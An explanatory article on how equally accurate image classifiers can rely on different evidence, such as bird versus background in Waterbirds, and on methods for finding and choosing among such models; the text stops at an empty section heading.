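# Editing image classifiers by choosing among equally accurate models that reason differently

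## What does it mean for equally accurate image classifiers to reason differently?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, for example by labelling a photograph of a bird with its species. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute an answer through many layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers find good weights by training the network on labelled examples, and many different sets of weights usually work about equally well for the same examples. Two networks trained on the same pictures can therefore be equally accurate while relying on different parts of the picture. If one relies on the bird and the other on the scenery behind it, a practitioner has good reason to prefer the first, even though their accuracy scores don't show the difference.

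### Training, testing and the Waterbirds images

Training searches for weights that make a single number, the loss, small. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Training lowers the average of this loss over all images. The loss is about 0.11 when the correct class gets a probability of 0.9, about 0.69 at 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot. Accuracy is simply the share of images that the classifier gets right.

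Developers usually split their labelled images into three sets. They fit the network's weights to the training set, use the validation set to choose among design options and finished models, and keep the test set aside until the end to estimate accuracy on new images. That estimate holds only for new images that resemble the test set. The backbone is the large part of the network that turns an image into internal features, and the last layer is the linear step that turns those features into one score per class.

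Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset, Waterbirds, that shows what can go wrong. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lakes) or forest. The "waterbird" class contains seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, and the "landbird" class contains all other species. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

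The background in these images is a confounder, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for assigning it, since a gull in front of a forest is still a waterbird. Confounders are also commonly called "shortcuts" or "spurious features".

One imaginary classifier answers from the background alone. Another answers from the bird alone and misclassifies one bird in twenty, whatever the background. Both are 95% accurate on images with the same mix as the training set, but they differ in worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and confounder that a classifier gets wrong most often. The bird classifier still scores 95%, while the background classifier scores zero because it gets every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. Real networks fall somewhere between. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network reached 97.3%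 on average and 60.0% on its worst group, while *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 93.5% and 91.4% for a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group.

These worst-group figures depend on Sagawa and colleagues having composed the images themselves, which let them spread each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds in the validation and test sets. To compute average accuracy, they weighted the results to match the training mix. In an ordinary project, as they point out, the validation set would be a random slice of the same skewed collection. A slice a quarter the size of the training set would hold about 14 waterbirds on land, and a classifier that got all 14 wrong would lose little more than one percentage point of accuracy. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses a version of Waterbirds in which background and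 label match in every training image. The labels fit the background as well as they fit the bird, so the method proposed there also needs unlabelled images in which the match is imperfect.

### From the Rashomon effect to the Rashomon set

Statisticians knew about this problem well before modern image classifiers. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. His main example is choosing five of thirty variables for a regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and many of them typically give an error within 1% of the lowest, but they differ in which variables appear to matter. Neural networks behave similarly. Breiman trained a small one 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct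 solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman saw this mostly as a warning against reading too much into one fitted model, and the proposed remedy was to average over many models. Rudin (2025) restates the warning in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, arguing that if many different models are equally good, an analyst cannot determine which of them generated the data.

Later work made the collection of good models an object of study in its own right. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as follows. Take a class of models F, a loss L, a reference model f₀ and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is

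R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε },

that is, every model in the class whose loss exceeds that of the reference model by at most ε. In the population version of the definition, L(f) is the expected loss over all the cases that could arise. In the in-sample version it is the average over the cases at hand, which is the only quantity anyone can compute directly. The reference model need not be the best possible one; Fisher and colleagues suggest that it could be a flowchart already in use in an emergency room.

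A practitioner sets the tolerance ε by deciding how much additional loss to accept for a wider choice of models, since the mathematics doesn't determine the right value. At ε = 0, the set contains only models at least as good as the reference model, and raising ε can only add models. Suppose the loss is the error rate and the reference model errs on 3% of the Waterbirds training mix. The background classifier, which errs on 5%, is in the set at a tolerance of two percentage points but not at a tolerance of one.

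The available alternatives depend on the kind of model. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, consider the set of equally accurate models intractable when all of an image network's weights can vary, so they fix the backbone and vary only the last layer. Every model in the resulting set uses the same internal features, so if the backbone does not detect beak shape, none of them can use it.

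The dataset matters just as much, but it is easy to overlook because the notation often leaves it out, as *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) notes. The background classifier counts as a good model on the skewed Waterbirds images, but on images where half of each kind of bird has the wrong background, its error rises to 50% and it no longer counts as a good model at any sensible tolerance. Donnelly and colleagues measure the loss on the training set. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it on validation data because a large network can overfit its training images. Using validation data guards against memorising, but not against a confounder that is equally strong in both sets.

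A large Rashomon set also doesn't guarantee a choice between different ways of reasoning. Feng and colleagues point out that neural networks often have endless near-optimal solutions that differ in their weights but hardly at all in their reasoning. Nobody can list the whole set, either. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) says the most common way to approximate it is to train repeatedly from different random starts and discard every model that falls outside the tolerance.

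### Different predictions and different reasons

Model multiplicity means that many models can perform a task with nearly the same accuracy but differ in their predictions or their reasoning. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) distinguish predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models assign different classes to the same input, from procedural multiplicity, where they differ in how they arrive at a class. Models that disagree on a prediction must differ internally, but models can also differ internally while making the same predictions. Black and colleagues cite two credit-scoring models that make identical predictions on every point in the data, even though one model's predictions are explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments.

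Two such models must still disagree on some conceivable input, or they would be the same function. If the data contain no such input, no test on those data will reveal the difference. For example, on a Waterbirds test set in which every background matches its bird, the background classifier and a flawless bird classifier agree on every image. They would disagree on an image of a gull pasted onto a forest.

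"Reasoning" here is shorthand for the input features that a model's output depends on. Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature as the loss after scrambling that feature across examples, divided by the loss before. A value of 1 means no reliance. If the loss is error rate and the two imaginary classifiers are tested on equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, shuffling the backgrounds leaves the bird classifier's error at 5%, which gives a reliance on background of 1. The background classifier's error rises from 5% to 50%, which gives a reliance of 10.

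Researchers often use attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction according to some explanation method. They do so because the background of an ordinary photograph can't be shuffled separately, as a column of tabular data can. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for equally accurate models that depend on different evidence, and treats low overlap between their attribution maps as a sign of it.

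Usage has since broadened. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and found that 35% of them dealt with predictive multiplicity. Under their general definition, two models exhibit multiplicity if they are close on every chosen measure of performance but differ by more than a stated threshold on some other measure, such as fairness, explanations or robustness. Attitudes have also changed since 2001. In an AIhub interview, *Studying multiplicity* (2026), Ganesh describes a general theme of the research, which is that some equally good interpretations of the data may be better than others in another respect, so a developer can choose among them.

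### Two classifiers whose reasoning is open to inspection

Choosing a model for its reasoning requires a way to see that reasoning. The last layer of a standard network weighs hundreds of unnamed features. Two designs replace these features with something easier to interpret.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the ProtoPNet, which scores classes by comparing parts of a new image with stored patches of training images, the prototypes. For bird photographs the backbone produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each a list of numbers describing one region of the picture. The network then measures the distance d between each cell and each prototype and converts it to a similarity,

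s = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + δ)],

where δ is a small constant. The similarity is large when cell and prototype nearly coincide and close to zero when they are far apart. For each prototype only the highest similarity anywhere in the grid counts. Finally, the last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the products to give the score of a class. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes per class, which makes 2,000 for 200 species, and lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy against the same backbones without prototypes.

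One of their test images shows a red-bellied woodpecker. Its similarity is 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of the wing. Suppose that the class also has a tree bark prototype, with a similarity of 5.0, and that two ProtoPNets differ only in their last-layer weights.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight in model A | Contribution in A | Weight in model B | Contribution in B |
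|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.50 | 1 | 6.50 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Wing | 4.39 | 1 | 4.39 | 0.5 | 2.20 |
| Bark | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 5.45 |
| Class score | | | 10.89 | | 10.90 |

The scores are nearly equal, but half of model B's score comes from the tree. If the same bird appears against open sky, the bark similarity falls to 1.0. Model A still gives 10.89, but model B gives 6.54. If another species scored 8, only model A would classify the bird correctly. Changing B into A requires new weights in the last layer but no changes to the backbone. Proto-RSet, the method of Donnelly and colleagues, lets users make such changes within a Rashomon set.

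Chen and colleagues offer an automatic way to prune background prototypes, which removes those whose most similar training patches come from a mixture of classes. This filter is likely to miss a confounder. For example, if water appears almost only behind waterbirds, the patches most similar to a water prototype will nearly all be labeled "waterbird".

A concept bottleneck model classifies images using named concepts instead of the image patches that a ProtoPNet uses. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), the network first predicts a list of concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. For birds, it predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and passes them to a single linear layer, so each species score is again a weighted sum. Training requires concept labels as well as class labels. A user can overwrite a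 predicted concept, which can change the class prediction. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the x-ray can correct that one value. On the bird task, the most accurate variant had an error of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

Naming the concepts offers some protection against a confounder. Koh and colleagues paired each species with its own type of background in training, then reshuffled the pairs for the test. The standard network had an error of 62.7%, and the best bottleneck models had an error of 48.2%, which is still very high. Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to many species sharing a concept such as black wings, so that the concept appears against many backgrounds and isn't tied to any one of them. They do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help.

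The weak point is the step from image to concept, which is still an ordinary neural network. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied explanation methods to that step and found that the predicted concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A unit labelled "wing colour" may therefore respond to something other than the wing, and even legible weights in the last layer would not reveal this.

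## Why does test accuracy not single out the model with sound reasoning?

Because an ordinary test set shares the skew of the training data, the images that could expose a confounder carry little weight in the average. Suppose that 95% of the test images show a bird on its usual background. One classifier leans heavily on the background and gets 94% of these images right but only 14% of the others. Its overall accuracy is

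0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%,

which is also the accuracy of a classifier that gets 90% right on both kinds of image.

Usual backgrounds outnumber unusual ones by 19 to 1, so one extra point of accuracy on the usual images makes up for a loss of 19 points on the rest. If the background classifier scored 95% instead of 94% on the usual images, its overall accuracy would be about 91%, and a developer who kept the most accurate model would choose it over the sound one. In a test set of 1,000 images, the difference shows up in the 50 with an unusual background, where the background classifier gets 7 right and the sound one gets 45. A developer who checked those 50 separately would see the problem, but would first have to know what the confounder is and which images lack it.

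### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The model the developer gets then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices in training.

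They distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the most accurate model on the available data has to use the confounder. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink may have carried information that the rest of the image lacked, in which case ignoring it would have lowered accuracy. In the bird example, the tie at 90% is underspecification, and the background classifier with 91% is a mild structural failure. A tie is easier for a practitioner who wants to switch models, because the sounder model is just as accurate on the test set.

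D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. Mean accuracy on the ordinary validation images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. They then ran stress tests, which use images chosen to probe a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the corrupted images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, two copies disagreed on 51% of images on average, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

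Medical classifiers behaved similarly. Ten retinal-image models differed only in the random seed for their final training stage, but their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Among ten skin-condition models, accuracy varied more than expected on one skin type, though D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

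All 50 networks lost most of their accuracy under pixelation. The average drop was 56 points, and the networks differed little by comparison, so choosing the best seed would have recovered only a few of those points.

### How often equally accurate models disagree

A September 2026 study, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separates the sources of randomness that D'Amour and colleagues had varied together. It trained pools of 100 small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, which has images of ten classes of objects and animals, and Fashion-MNIST, which has images of ten types of clothing. The networks in one pool differed only in their starting weights, those in another only in the order of the training images, and those in a third only in the pattern of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In a fourth pool, everything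 varied.

Accuracy hardly depended on the source of randomness. When all sources varied and each training step used 32 images, accuracy was 86.7% on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.4 points) and 93.1% on Fashion-MNIST (standard deviation 0.2 points). The study then kept the models whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best one, using margins from 0.1 to 3 points, and measured ambiguity, the share of test images on which at least two of these models disagree. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and mostly stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST.

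An image counts as ambiguous if just one of as many as 100 models disagrees with the rest, so two models picked at random disagree on far fewer than 50% of images.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues studied the same question for medical images in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). They trained 50 models for each of the 20 combinations of five datasets (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal OCT scans and X-rays) and four network designs. The models in each combination started from the same pretrained backbone with different random last layers, and training updated the whole network. A statistical test could not distinguish 998 of the 1,000 models from the most accurate model in their combination.

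Some predictions nevertheless depended on the seed. The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Part of the reason is that when there are few test images, models can differ considerably in accuracy and still be statistically indistinguishable. Accuracy among the 50 ResNet-50 models for breast ultrasound varied by up to 16 points, yet the statistical test found no significant difference.

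Lockfisch and colleagues also note that two independently trained, well-calibrated networks should disagree about as often as a single network errs, which would be about 13% of the time on CIFAR-10. More accurate models therefore tend to disagree less. When the researchers replaced a small network with a larger one of the same family, accuracy on the OCT scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images with unanimous predictions rose by 9.9 percentage points. On X-rays, neither figure changed much, although about 5% of images switched between unanimous and disputed predictions.

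Even when all the models agree, their reasoning may be unsound. In every dataset, Lockfisch and colleagues found images that the models consistently misclassified. A confounder shared by all 50 models would cause such errors, and comparing the models would not reveal it.

Picking the seed with the highest test score is of little use. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates that the true error rate varies between repeated training runs on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points, so larger differences on a particular test set are mostly luck. The variance grows when the test images come from a different distribution than the training images, which fits the results of D'Amour and colleagues.

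### Whether the models look at different evidence

Disagreement in predictions doesn't reveal what a model relied on. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* gets closer to that by comparing attribution maps for pairs of models that predict the same class for the same image. It computes how much the two maps overlap in their highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of input values. On tabular data, the maps overlapped clearly less for networks with different starting weights than for networks that differed only in data order or dropout. On the image collections, the gap between these sources of randomness was smaller, and widening the accuracy tolerance barely changed the overlap. The study notes that low overlap does not prove that two models work by different mechanisms.

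In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) had reported a much starker result. They trained identical networks with different seeds, then trained a simple classifier to tell which network an attribution map came from. If M is the classifier's accuracy, consistency is 1 − 2|M − 0.5|, so it equals 1 when the maps are impossible to tell apart and 0 when the classifier is always right. Consistency was about 0.07 for networks that recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, and 0.33 for networks that detected fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. This measure is very sensitive, because a slight but regular difference in a few pixels can identify a network even when both networks rely on the same organ.

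Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, have evidence that bears more directly on confounders. Their networks predicted people's ratings of the authenticity of AI-generated images, rather than classifying the images. They froze six pretrained backbones and trained ten small prediction heads on each, using different random splits of 1,367 images. The best models' predictions correlated with the human ratings at about 0.63, roughly 80% of the maximum that noise in the ratings allows.

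People's ratings of authenticity and technical quality correlated at 0.84 for these images, so a model could predict authenticity well by tracking quality alone. Re Depaolini and Hasson checked for this by removing the part of the authenticity ratings that quality accounts for.

| Backbone | Correlation with authenticity ratings | Correlation after removing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 |
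| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

VGG19 has higher test accuracy than EfficientNetB3, but almost all of its success comes from using quality as a proxy. A developer who chose between the two by test accuracy would pick VGG19.

The attribution maps differed as well. Within one architecture, Grad-CAM maps correlated at 0.78 to 0.99 across the ten versions. Across architectures, agreement was at best moderate. It was close to zero for every pair except the two VGG networks (0.35) when the maps came from a method that masks patches of the image and records the change in the prediction. The high agreement within an architecture is partly due to the design, because all ten versions used the same frozen features. Even so, the top 5% of the Grad-CAM maps from the ten DenseNet161 versions overlapped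 by only 0.41 (shared area divided by combined area), although their predictions were very similar (a correlation of 0.90).

### How much of the difference could be noise

An attribution map depends on the explanation method as well as the model. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three comparisons: the same method run twice on one model, the same method on two models, and two methods on one model. The paper uses text and tabular data, but the same distinctions apply to images.

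An explanation method that relies on random sampling can give different answers when run twice on the same prediction. For one such method, KernelSHAP, the average distance between repeated explanations fell from 0.61 with 25 samples to 0.16 with 125 on a dataset of bean measurements. Müller and colleagues found that the default settings in a popular software library were too low for many of their models. Sampling noise can't explain all of the image results, because several of the methods involve no sampling. Watson and colleagues found one of these, integrated gradients, even less consistent than a sampling method.

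Disagreement between explanation methods is harder to dismiss. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows different methods highlighting different pixels for the same network and image. Many pixel-level maps also contain abrupt fluctuations, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether these reflect features the model learned or limitations of the method. Two networks could therefore have little overlap in their top 5% of pixels even if both rely on a bird's head.

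Individual attribution maps can vary from one training run to the next, but coarser comparisons seem more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks whole regions of an image by their contribution and compares these rankings between models. Its main correlations stayed stable across seeds for two network designs.

The explanation method can also hide differences between models. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the weights in the last three layers of a trained network, which destroys what those layers had learned. Maps of pixel importance made from plain gradients changed a great deal (a rank correlation of 0.42 with the originals), but maps from a method called SplitLRP ranked the pixels almost exactly as before. A practitioner using SplitLRP could therefore conclude that two models reason alike when they do not.

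These results suggest giving less weight to pixel overlap than to findings that don't need an attribution map. Those findings include the VGG result, which relies only on predictions and human ratings, and the stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues. The results don't show what percentage of the measured difference is noise.

### Why many training runs can share one confounder

Even if different seeds produce different models, training many may not yield one with sound reasoning, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules in preference to complex ones. This tendency is called simplicity bias, and *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form of it. When several features each predicted the label perfectly, networks relied only on the simplest, whatever the architecture, training algorithm or starting weights.

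*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested this tendency on images of simple coloured shapes. In the training set, colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of them determined the label. The networks were then tested on images where the cues conflicted. Three very different architectures all relied on colour, with close to 100% accuracy when colour defined the correct answer. For two of them, accuracy was at chance, one in three, when any other cue defined it. The ranking of cues was nearly the same across ten random starts. When the researchers left colour out of the linked cues, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age.

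Networks that classify by shape fit the linked training images just as well, so they belong to the same Rashomon set. Scimeca and colleagues obtained networks for the less preferred cues by training on images where only that cue matched the label. They found that solutions based on simple cues fill a far larger part of the space of weights, so ordinary training is much more likely to end at one of them. If one run in a hundred ended at a sound rule, the chance that none of 50 runs did would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A pool of retrained models can therefore have varied pixel maps even though every model relies on the confounder. Some methods avoid this by training the models to differ from one another.

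Confounders in real data are rarely perfect, which weakens the simplicity bias. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) finds that networks still use complex features for examples that simple features cannot classify. In Waterbirds, the background does not match the bird in 5% of the training images, which may be why the standard network of Sagawa and colleagues scored 60% on its worst group rather than zero. But *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on Waterbirds still show the bias, since they depend on only a few dimensions of their input.

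Which rule a model learns also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and the corrections for its mistakes. Suppose that a bird rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a background rule but makes no mistakes. If the background rule errs on 5% of images, correcting it takes about 0.29 bits per image, so the bird rule becomes the shorter description after about 3,500 images. If the background matches the label in every image, the background rule needs no corrections and remains the shorter description however many images there are. Marty and colleagues also identify cases where more data does harm, because it makes a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

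### Large pretrained models

Work from 2025 and 2026 indicates that even models trained on hundreds of millions of varied images still have this problem. CLIP, a widely used network that learns to match images with captions, can score how well each patch of a picture fits a text. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) finds that background patches score higher than the bird in every group of Waterbirds. The order is reversed on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the confounder lies within the face. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity to backgrounds in CLIP and newer encoders. It also shows that additional pretraining on synthetic images can reduce this sensitivity. After that pretraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90% even when every training image had the usual background.

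Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for confounders in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o, one such model, had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o and human reviewers to narrow these down to errors that a misleading feature seemed to explain, such as an umbrella that makes a sunny scene look rainy. For each case, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without. They kept the 124 cases where at least one of three models lost at least 30 points of accuracy when the feature was present.

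On the generated images with the misleading feature, the best of 15 models answered 51% of questions correctly, compared with 82% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Guessing would have given 41%. Telling GPT-4o to watch for misleading features raised its accuracy on these images from 43% to 58%. The weakness exists, but these results don't measure how common it is, because Yang and colleagues deliberately selected cases where models fail. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists links between objects and their usual backgrounds as an important reason why such models report objects that are not in the picture.

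## How can one obtain accurate models that reason differently?

The simplest way to get another model is to retrain the same network with a new random seed. But a new seed gives no control over which evidence the model uses, and simplicity bias makes it likely that many runs will rely on the same confounder. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make models differ deliberately. Some methods reward a model for predicting differently from another model, while others influence which evidence it uses.

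### New seeds and dropout

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn trained two networks independently on their version of Waterbirds, where every training image has the usual background. An ensemble of the two had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Picking the better network using labelled images with a more even mix of backgrounds raised this only to 36.0%, because both networks relied on the background.

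Retraining is also slow, and dropout produces variants much faster. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, and developers normally use it only during training. If they apply it to a finished network, each random pattern of switched-off parts gives a slightly different classifier. In *DIVERSE*, Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026) used this method, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Hsu and colleagues, to produce 640 variants on CIFAR-10 in six and a half minutes. Training 640 networks from new seeds took 12.6 hours.

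Dropout variants tend to stay close to the network they came from. Feng and colleagues built sets of ten concept bottleneck models with dropout and with new random seeds, then compared the concepts that the models predicted for two similar bird species. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional to each other, and its average between models was 0.98 for dropout and 0.80 for new seeds. None of the dropout variants was accurate enough on the same bird photographs to fall within the allowed tolerance of the reference model's accuracy.

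### Searching for disagreement around one trained network

Eerlings and colleagues presented DIVERSE at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Like dropout, it produces variants of one trained network without further training, but it searches for variants that disagree with the original. The weights of the reference model stay fixed. DIVERSE adds small steps between its layers that scale and shift the internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. An activation h becomes

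γ(z) · h + β(z), with γ(z) = 1 + tanh(zW₁) and β(z) = tanh(zW₂).

Here z is a short list of numbers, often two or four, that controls every added step in the network. The matrices W₁ and W₂ are random and fixed. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the scaling factor stays between 0 and 2 and the shift between −1 and 1. Setting z to zero gives the reference model, and any other z gives a candidate.

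An evolution strategy then looks for good values of z. It draws a batch of candidates at random, scores each one, moves the centre and shape of the random draw towards the best scorers, and repeats. The score, or fitness, is

F(z) = D(z) · exp(−Δ(z)² / 2ε²).

D(z) measures disagreement with the reference model on the training images. It gives equal weight to the share of images whose predicted class changes and to how far the predicted probabilities move. Δ(z) is the relative increase in training loss, and ε is the tolerance.

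Suppose that ε is 0.05. A candidate with a disagreement of 0.10 and a loss 5% above the reference scores 0.10 × 0.61 = 0.061. Another candidate disagrees twice as much, but its loss is 15% above the reference, so it scores 0.20 × 0.011 = 0.002. The search therefore favours candidates that change many predictions without raising the loss much. After the search, Eerlings and colleagues keep the candidates that perform within the tolerance on validation images, and they measure diversity on separate test images.

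They tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), PneumoniaMNIST (small chest X-rays) and CIFAR-10. The times to produce 640 candidates on one graphics card were as follows.

| Method | MNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1 h 58 min | 8 h 16 min | 12 h 37 min |
| DIVERSE | 3 min 16 s | 7 min 15 s | 8 min 42 s |
| Dropout | 1 min 57 s | 5 min 47 s | 6 min 30 s |

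On CIFAR-10, DIVERSE was about 87 times as fast as retraining and produced more diverse models than dropout on every measure. However, retraining produced the most diverse models in most comparisons.

Many of the candidates counted in the table may fall outside the Rashomon set. On CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, runs with 640 candidates, which search over eight numbers in z, found acceptable models only at tolerances of 0.03 or more. With 16 or more numbers, the search found none at any tolerance up to 0.05. On MNIST, where the network had only three layers, the search still worked with 64 numbers. Eerlings and colleagues suggest that good candidates are harder to find in deeper networks with many added steps. A practitioner with a deep network can therefore explore only a few directions around the reference model.

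The method has a more basic limit for removing confounders because its fitness function rewards different predictions on the training images. If every background in those images matches its bird, a candidate that switched from relying on the background to relying on the bird would make almost the same predictions and get a fitness near zero. Eerlings and colleagues caution that their method does not guarantee models that differ in interpretable or causally meaningful ways.

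### Forbidding the reasons of earlier models

An older method acts on the reasons directly. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed training several accurate models that rely on different evidence, so that an expert could inspect them and choose. They measured a model's reliance on each pixel by the input gradient, which is how much the model's output changes with a tiny change in that pixel.

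They first considered the case in which someone already knows which pixels should not matter. That person supplies a mask A, with A = 1 for every pixel that should be irrelevant in a given image and A = 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²,

where n runs over images, k over classes, d over pixel values and i over the network's weights θ. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with y for the true class and ŷ for the predicted probabilities. The second term grows when the log probabilities are sensitive to a masked pixel. The third discourages large weights. Where A is zero the second term vanishes, so a developer can annotate only some of the images.

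The penalty only shrinks gradients where they should be small. Ross and colleagues did not try to enlarge them elsewhere, because a confident model can have small gradients even at relevant pixels, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ₁, the strength of the penalty, because a validation set with the same confounder would favour too weak a penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large. If λ₁ is much higher, the network stops learning the labels.

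The first test used artificial images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners all had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image, but the network learned the corner rule from every random start. When the researchers masked the corners, it learned the other rule. Getting it to switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training step included some of them.

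The second test, Decoy MNIST, added a confounder to handwritten digits. Each image had a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a random corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. A small network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. The same network scored 96% on the test set of ordinary MNIST. When Ross and colleagues masked the squares during training, accuracy on the decoy test set returned to the level for ordinary MNIST.

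A developer who doesn't know the confounder cannot draw the mask. For this case Ross and colleagues proposed a loop, which they call "find-another-explanation":

1. Train a model with no mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on all the training images, and mark the pixel values where the gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one in that image. This usually marks 2% to 5% of them.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked values.
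4. Add the values that the new model relies on to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

On the coloured images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no valid rule left to use, so its gradients were noisy and its accuracy was no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, one round of the loop restored ordinary test accuracy, although nobody had told the network about the grey squares. In later rounds the gradients followed the strokes of the digits more closely, but by the last round the model had begun to use the squares again in some cases. Later models are therefore not always sounder than earlier ones, and someone still has to inspect them all.

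These confounders were easy to isolate. A grey square covers 16 of 784 pixels, about 2% of the image, so one round of marking can cover most of the square. But the water behind a bird covers a large part of the photograph. If the loop forbids the strongest 5% of pixels, the next model can rely on a different patch of the same water. Ross and colleagues also point out that when single pixels mean little to people, gradients may be hard to interpret and masks hard to specify. They tested only small networks with two hidden layers.

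### Training models to disagree on unlabelled images

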